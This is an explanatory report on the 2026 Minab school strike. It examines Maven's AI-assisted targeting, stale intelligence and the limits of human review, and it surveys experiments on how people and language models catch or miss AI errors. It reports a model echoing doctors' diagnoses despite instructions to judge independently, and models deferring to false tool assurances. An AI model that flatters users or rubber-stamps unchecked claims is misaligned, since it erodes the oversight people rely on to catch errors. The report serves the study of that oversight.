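On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American intelligence records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Although the Israeli officers who reportedly approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds might have caught more mistakes with more time, extra time alone might not have prevented the Minab strike, because anyone who compared the target with the official record would have found that they matched.

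### Deaths, responsibility and an unpublished report

Counts of the dead differ. The most detailed comes from the news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), which lists 156 people: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. An Iranian deputy justice minister put the figure at 168 in Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives over 170. Early Iranian claims reached 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, which noted that the US government had not confirmed any count. UN experts first reported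 the deaths of at least 165 schoolgirls, but EFE counts 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, linked the damage to an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives in May. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a war crime. They concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

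The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to delay publication until after the elections. The report was still unpublished on 27 November. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but this requirement would have no effect while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

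The public therefore knows of the findings mostly from anonymous officials involved in the investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg for the article that the Los Angeles Times carried. They describe small failures that accumulated: old intelligence, rushed planning, too much reliance on AI, and cuts to the staff who protect civilians.

### A record that was years out of date

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis that dates the dividing fence to between 2013 and 2016, and reports that the old data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Air Force Times notes that the school had a website and was active on social media.

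At least one American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. For more than six years, the correct information did not reach the people who needed it.

### What Maven does, and Claude's part in it

Investigators told Bloomberg that the site, still under its old classification, was entered into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes software that combines many sources of data on one map, 179 of them at Central Command in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images for possible targets and mark them with yellow boxes. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time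 to strike, order the attack and watch the result, work that previously took eight or nine separate systems.

Language models, added later, let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns in thousands of detections and develop courses of action. An official at the agency that handles satellite imagery credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Neither figure measures accuracy. The model was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

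No published evidence shows that Claude or any other language model nominated the school as a target. Accounts of what Claude did that day conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) summarises the Washington Post's account, in which Maven, powered in part by Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Forecast International considers one press description of Claude's role inaccurate. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years.

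"Suggesting" a target could mean finding a new one or moving one already listed higher up the list. If people had listed the compound long before the war, the software may have contributed by ranking it for the first day. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the narrower point that AI was one part of a targeting process run by people, and that nothing reported so far shows software choosing the school by itself.

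### Why several reviewers could miss the same error

A proposed target passes through several stages of review, which the military calls the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally taken part. If they all start from the same record, they can each do their job correctly and still approve a strike on a school. A lawyer who asks whether a Guard naval facility is a lawful target will conclude that it is. A commander who asks whether it matters to the campaign will probably reach the same conclusion, since the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. To find the error, somebody has to check another source to see whether the site is still what the record describes.

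Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. The false report about the Chinese ship had the same weakness, because later readers saw a conclusion without the evidence needed to test it.

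Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and investigators do not know why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. The staff may therefore have taken the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, which would be an error of omission. Semafor's sources blame people for the strike and the investigators mention over-reliance on AI, but these explanations are compatible, because people can be at fault for trusting software to do a check it was never built to do.

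A civilian-harm team might have supplied the missing information. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who will be there and look for less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth had cut their staff across the Pentagon by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and officials could not tell whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

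What would have happened without Maven is also uncertain. Staff working by hand from the same database would have had the same wrong classification. But CSIS describes the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. Staff who could strike only about 100 targets might have left the school off their list, or kept it on because of the Guard navy's importance.

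### Minutes per target

Responsible Statecraft argues that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day, which may be true of targets that appear that day. But staff can review buildings and other fixed sites beforehand, so the time they have depends on when they receive the target list as well as on the pace of the strikes. Before the Iran war, the order for an overwhelming attack shortened the time for review, and Maven cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the first day's targets or how long they had.

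An invented example shows how the numbers interact. If one person reviews each target, the average time available is

minutes per target = 60 × reviewers × hours each / targets

If 20 reviewers each work ten hours on 1,000 targets, they have an average of 12 minutes per target. If two people must review every target independently, each review can take only six minutes. Suppose a thorough check, in which the reviewer compares old and new images and looks for schools and clinics, takes 30 minutes. Checking every target once would then take 50 reviewers ten hours, or 20 reviewers 25 hours.

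The unit could also divide its time unevenly. A three-minute look at every target would take 50 of the 200 working hours and leave enough time for 300 thorough checks. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 records are out of date and that a thorough check always reveals this. If the quick look only repeats what is in the record, the choice of 300 sites is no better than random, and the reviewers will find about six of the 20 errors. If the quick look uses a separate civilian map that shows 15 of the 20 sites as schools or clinics, the reviewers can check all 15 thoroughly and find at least 15 errors in the same 200 hours.

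Real reviewers would also make mistakes, and more of them under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests of AI systems do not adequately assess how people work with them under stress or in a military hierarchy. In experiments, people working under time limits corrected fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers, but they were solving puzzles and had no superior waiting for their answers.

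Several witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news outlet, reports that one of them, an AI governance researcher, said an approval button does not prove effective control. Approval can become a formality when software produces results faster than an operator can assess them, especially if the operator is handling several systems at once. This was expert opinion, without a measured error rate, but the arithmetic of review time supports it.

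### The triage trap

Reviewers can also lack a better option. Six weeks before the strike, Talbert (2026) described in *The Triage Trap* how software can determine which options reach a commander. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, distinguishes this from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system shows a single target, which the commander can only approve or reject.

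Suppose a headquarters wants to silence an enemy radio station. It could bomb the building, destroy the antenna, jam the signal or wait until the staff go home. If the software presents only the bombing, the officer reviewing it may identify the building correctly but never consider that destroying the antenna would be enough. Training the officer to be more sceptical might lead them to reject the bombing, but would not produce the other three options. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

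Talbert's main example comes from a training exercise. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to track a disguised role-player who left by a side exit, and it gave that camera a lower priority. When another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. The analyst could correct the mistake because the footage was still available and a second source had prompted a check. Filtering is more dangerous when reviewers have neither the original data nor a second source that gives them a reason to look at it.

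Commanders have always depended on staff who discard options before a briefing, and Talbert offers no measurements showing that software discards more good ones than people do. A commander can ask a staff officer what else the team considered, but software could keep a list of the options it rejected. Talbert's argument is strongest where the system keeps no such list or nobody has time to read it.

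Minab only partly fits the argument. Reviewers did see the target, and nothing published suggests that Maven filtered out the 2019 remarks. The remarks were in a system with no link to the main database, but the effect on a reviewer was the same as if software had hidden them. One of Talbert's proposed safeguards, a one-sentence reason for each strike, would probably not have helped, because "This is a Guard naval facility" would have been clear and convincing even though it was false.

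### Where the saved time goes

The military argues that Maven's faster processing leaves people more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that before such tools, staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour or quality, but gives no error rates. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also describes the potential for better-informed decisions, but notes risks.

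The benefit depends on how many targets each person must then handle. Suppose an analyst used to spend ten hours on a target, including 18 minutes (3%) on analysis, and software cuts data collection to one hour. If the analyst still handles one target a day, nine hours remain for analysis. If commanders expect eight a day, each target gets 75 minutes, including 15 for analysis, three fewer than before. An army can also keep the number of targets the same and cut staff, as the exercise in which 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 suggests.

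The first day in Iran suggests that the military used the gain mainly to hit more targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the first day's pace was roughly three times the average. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the military deploys these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials think the software largely did what it was programmed to do, but the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

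Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser, has argued that the speed of AI should give people more opportunity for judgement, not replace it. He also described how speed can mislead a careful analyst, who suspects a house because a black pickup truck is parked nearby and asks an AI system for supporting evidence. Within seconds the system finds 15,000 items that seem to confirm the suspicion, but it is the wrong house. This can happen without the system inventing anything, because it does what the analyst asked and leaves out whatever does not fit. Many of the items may also share one original source. The Young Journalists Club, which relays Moore's example, is hostile to the US military, but the reasoning does not depend on the outlet.

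The Pentagon plans still more automation in its AI strategy of January 2026. The strategy includes an "agent network" project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The plan is not evidence that such agents work. In the letter that Gulf News describes, the three senators who asked for an investigation of the ship report also criticised a Defense Department strategy. They said it treats governance requirements as obstacles to adopting AI faster.

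*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) accepts that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and concludes that they should redesign it, with allied governments agreeing in advance which judgements must stay with people. Under British doctrine, for instance, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. Software might help with both judgements, but a strike on the wrong building fails both tests, and neither adviser can tell from an outdated record that the building is the wrong one.

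### Changes since the strike

Palantir has since added checks to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule it out, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The evidence that they work is one anonymous person's statement, in the September 2026 account, that they had "already caught some anomalies". It is unclear how many anomalies they caught, whether any would have led to a wrongful strike, how often the checks raised false alarms, or whether they use a language model.

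Even an imperfect recheck could save a lot of work. Suppose that, in the invented example, it flags 15 of the 20 outdated records and 50 of the 980 sound ones. Reviewers could investigate all 65 flags in 32.5 hours, compared with 500 hours for a thorough check of every target. But five outdated records would go unflagged, and reviewers might look at them less carefully than before for that reason. The recheck also needs access to information outside the main database. Otherwise, it would miss an observation stored in a separate system, like the one from 2019.

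Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would guard against targets invented by a model. It might not have saved the school, because human analysts presumably compiled the outdated database, which could have counted as the second source. A more useful rule for such cases would require recent evidence about the site, whether or not AI helped collect it.

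The House's annual defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The change could bring some planning software under the directive's rules on testing and training.

### Tracing AI's part in civilian deaths

Outsiders can rarely establish what AI contributed to a strike, and the Pentagon cannot always do so either. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Its records on civilian harm may also be getting worse. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped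 a records database while cutting staff and developing an AI assistant to speed up the work.

The best available comparison concerns Somalia, where the U.S. military introduced Maven's computer vision, which was not a language model, in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) used records from the monitoring group Airwars and found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Reported American strikes rose from 64 in the two years before its introduction to 153 in the two years after, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79 (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

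Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, but with so few strikes, that difference could be due to chance. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by designating it an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that they would not harm civilians. This change alone could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

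Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and notes that the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI. Disclosure alone would not allow a similar comparison for the war in Iran. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes there, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so there are hardly any strikes without Maven to use for comparison.

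## Experiments on ways to make reviewers catch errors

Experiments are needed to find out which way of reviewing AI advice works best, because wartime records like those from Somalia cannot show this. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that training might reduce automation bias among military staff, but changing what reviewers see on the screen, or when they see it, may be quicker than retraining thousands of people.

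### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, provide the best baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). Few of these involved generative AI, the category that includes language models. Their October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

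| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. In the 2024 analysis, this shortfall appeared when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), but not when they created something such as a text or an image (+0.19, which could be due to chance). Approving a target resembles choosing among fixed options, while drafting a plan resembles creating a text.

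The update suggests that the problem is not disappearing, although *Confirmation bias* reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, though, and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results vary so much between experiments that neither average can predict what would happen in a particular headquarters.

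People can benefit from an AI system's advice and still do worse than the system alone. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice from a system that was right 73% of the time. The advice helped them avoid many mistakes, but they also overruled it when it was right. For example, someone who accepted 74% of the system's wrong answers and rejected 15% of its right ones would be right 69% of the time. In a bird-identification task with the same design, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

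An army that will not let software approve strikes cannot use the AI alone, however accurate it is. It can still compare its reviewers' decisions with the AI's to see how much accuracy it loses by using reviewers, and whether another procedure would recover some of it.

### Questioning the advice in cyber-intelligence

The experiment closest to military intelligence work is part of a dissertation on automation bias in military cyber-intelligence. Its 156 participants judged cases based on intercepted signals, geospatial data or open sources, with either low or high ambiguity. They worked with one of three methods or with no help:

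- Adversarial questioning challenges a conclusion with questions such as "What would we expect to see if this were false?"
- Alternative scenario generation requires other explanations for the same evidence.
- Probability aids help people work out how much a piece of evidence should change their estimate.

Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points compared with no help, and it helped more when the evidence was ambiguous. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 39 people, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 18 points. The best of three methods in a small experiment also tends to look better than it is. The reported effect, 1.3 times the spread of individual scores, is about twice the average benefit that the meta-analyses found from simply giving people AI.

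The dissertation's abstract leaves out who the participants were, whether the AI was a language model, how often its advice was wrong, and how long each method took, so it is unclear how far the result applies. The method could be too slow for a headquarters to use. If the questions added three minutes per target, 1,000 targets would need 50 more hours of work.

The error rate matters because overall accuracy can rise even when people reject more good advice. Suppose questioning made people reject 30 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 4 points more of the right advice. If half the advice were wrong, accuracy would rise by 13 points (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 4), as in the experiment. If only 10% were wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.6 points (0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 4).

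The dissertation also reports 50 exercises in which one team attacked and another defended. Analysts and AI together detected 71% of attacks, compared with 46% for analysts alone and 39% for AI alone. If the two had worked separately and missed attacks independently, at least one of them would have caught about 67%, so most of the gain could come from having two chances to notice each attack. The abstract doesn't report a false alarm rate.

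Other research makes the main result more believable. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which questions that made users reason about a language model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on bad suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong, though they found the most effective methods frustrating. Okumura's added sentence, by contrast, asked the model rather than the person to reconsider. The dissertation justifies testing adversarial questioning on working analysts, but the 13-point result is too uncertain for an army to base plans on.

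### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another method is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, then keep or change their own. Everyone in the West Point aircraft task followed this order, so the task could not show whether it helped.

The best test with a language model comes from medicine. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a customised GPT-4. Forty-three of them answered first and then gave the model the case and their answers. The model offered its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctors' and commented on the differences. The other 27 could use the model from the start.

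Doctors who answered first improved from 75% to 82% after they saw the model's view. Those who had the model from the start scored 85%, and the model alone averaged 87%. The gap between the two groups of doctors could be due to chance, but those who had the model from the start scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first therefore showed no advantage in accuracy, and it took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding the six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

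Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the model's advice, so the trial cannot show how often doctors would have caught one. It did reveal that the model tended to repeat the doctor's answers, despite instructions to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. An analyst could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. To prevent this, the software would have to produce its answer before it receives the analyst's.

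People who have committed to an answer may also become hard to correct. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested an AI-enabled decision-support system for medical emergencies. Some participants answered before the recommendation appeared. When the recommendation was wrong, 29 of these early answers stayed right and at most two changed from right to wrong. When it was right, 51 stayed wrong and only 15 changed from wrong to right. Participants chose when to answer, so those who answered early may already have been more confident.

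Deciding first does not always protect people from bad advice either. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, which did not use a language model, pathologists moved on average about halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's, and the AI's estimate influenced them more under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that deciding first and similar interruptions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a study in which three such methods failed when 373 people judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent.

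### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if checking it takes less work than solving the problem from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. Suppose a model advises against sending tanks over a bridge. If it cites the weight limit on page 4 of a survey, an officer can check this in a minute, but checking two pages of engineering argument may take longer than asking an engineer.

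Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. The experiment varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. Better models may contradict themselves less often, which would make one of the few effective warning signs rarer.

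In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 update people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. The gain may have come from accepting more of the AI's advice, right and wrong, rather than from catching more errors. Explanations may also have had this effect in the Israeli experiments on strike approval.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people did logic problems and visual estimates with a language model's help. A permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that only hinted at the answer each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases. But they generally failed to make people's reliance match how reliable the advice was, and some people became more confident after a poor decision. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that the highlighting and the hints often slowed people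 down.

### Following a claim to its source

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs to do. Explanations increased reliance on right answers more than links did, but links had the better effect overall. However, the participants were not analysts, and the questions had factual answers.

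It is less clear that people checked the sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that people in earlier research clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the benefit may have come from seeing credible names, since the researchers had chosen accurate, high-quality sources. An intelligence report that cites a respected agency could gain credibility the same way, even if the agency's document does not support the claim.

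Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. Their 208 online participants each reviewed eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a verdict from a small language model and two documents that participants could open with a click. They had up to five minutes to accept the verdict or ask for more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Those who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations, and those who trusted it less relied more on the documents.

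Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the documents prevented. It does suggest that people will use evidence they can open with one click, if they are allowed to see it.

Showing evidence can also create unjustified trust. *VArify* (2026) cites research in which specialists in knowledge graphs (maps of linked facts) trusted a language model's wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

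### A second judgement made separately

In the last method, a person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the organisation accepts the answer. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary advice in ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again, but none were military. Most of the aids were classifiers or statistical models.

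Berger and colleagues reconstructed the separate procedure, rather than running it live, by pairing people who had answered the same cases without advice. The reconstructed procedure did better than ordinary advice in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The table shows how often the final answer was right when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | One person sees the advice and decides | A second person decides separately |
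|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with a correct AI far more often. But the second person tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone.

Suppose an analyst is right in 70% of cases and an AI in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 cases, both would be right in 56, only the AI in 24, and only the analyst in 14. At the rates in the table, ordinary advice would produce about 75 right answers (56 + 0.34 × 24 + 0.80 × 14). The separate procedure would produce about 80 (56 + 0.71 × 24 + 0.47 × 14), about the same as the AI alone. If the second analyst's mistakes were also unrelated to the AI's, the total would be about 83.

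The separate procedure gains by rejecting good advice less often, but it also accepts bad advice more often. In this example, it accepts about 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, compared with 9 under ordinary advice. If acting on wrong advice does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, as would often be true of a strike on a building, ordinary advice is the safer choice.

The procedure also needs more staff. In Berger and colleagues' data, a second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases. A senior analyst might be best for this role, because accuracy rose most when the second person was among the top third of performers.

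### One invented claim under each method

Suppose a language model reads a month of reports and writes: "The militia is about to attack the port. Eight trucks reached its depot on Monday, and trucks also arrived in the week before four of the last five attacks." Nobody has measured how well each method would work on a claim like this, but some methods are much more promising than others for this type of mistake.

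The model may have misread a number in the original report, which mentions three trucks. Anyone who opened a link to that report would see the mistake. The model's explanation would probably repeat the wrong number. An analyst who had read the reports and made a judgement before seeing the model's answer might notice the difference, but one who had only skimmed them would not.

Now suppose every fact is right, but trucks arrive in 80% of all weeks because the depot needs food. They would come before about 80% of attacks by coincidence. Checking the sources would not expose the mistake. Adversarial questioning could, if someone asked how often trucks arrive without an attack, and an analyst looking for alternative scenarios might think of routine deliveries. A probability aid would show that trucks are as common before attacks as at any other time, so their arrival should not change the estimate.

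The model might instead have left out a report that most of the militia's fighters had gone home for the harvest. Links would lead only to the reports the model had used. An analyst who read the whole file before seeing the claim, or a second analyst who worked separately, would have the best chance of finding the missing report.

The hardest case, like that of the school in Minab, is a depot that the militia sold two years ago but that every database still lists under the militia's name. The source would support the claim, and two analysts working separately from the same database would probably agree with the AI, so there would be no second review. Questioning would help only if it led someone to look for recent evidence outside the database.

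The claim could also be true. Adversarial questioning can raise doubts about almost any warning based on incomplete evidence, so a reviewer might dismiss signs of a real attack as routine deliveries.

### Language models as checkers

A second language model could ask the questions or compare each claim with its source in seconds. But models can also defer to the tools whose output they are supposed to check. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with software code, where the right answer is easier to establish than in intelligence. They had models from four companies look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, with notes from an automatic analysis tool. Some notes were false, either listing a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or listing an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

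False assurances, which the models in effect accepted, lowered the share of real flaws they detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because they often led the model to look for the check and find it. For a model checking targets, the dangerous false notes would be assurances that a site is still military or that no civilians live nearby.

Instructions in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem, and the most promising one failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes had failed before it gave a verdict. When the assurances were false, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain could be due to chance.

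That step worked because the model could check the notes against the code itself. A model that checks an intelligence report would need the original intercepts and recent images. If it had only the database that the first model used, it could wrongly confirm that the militia still owns the depot.
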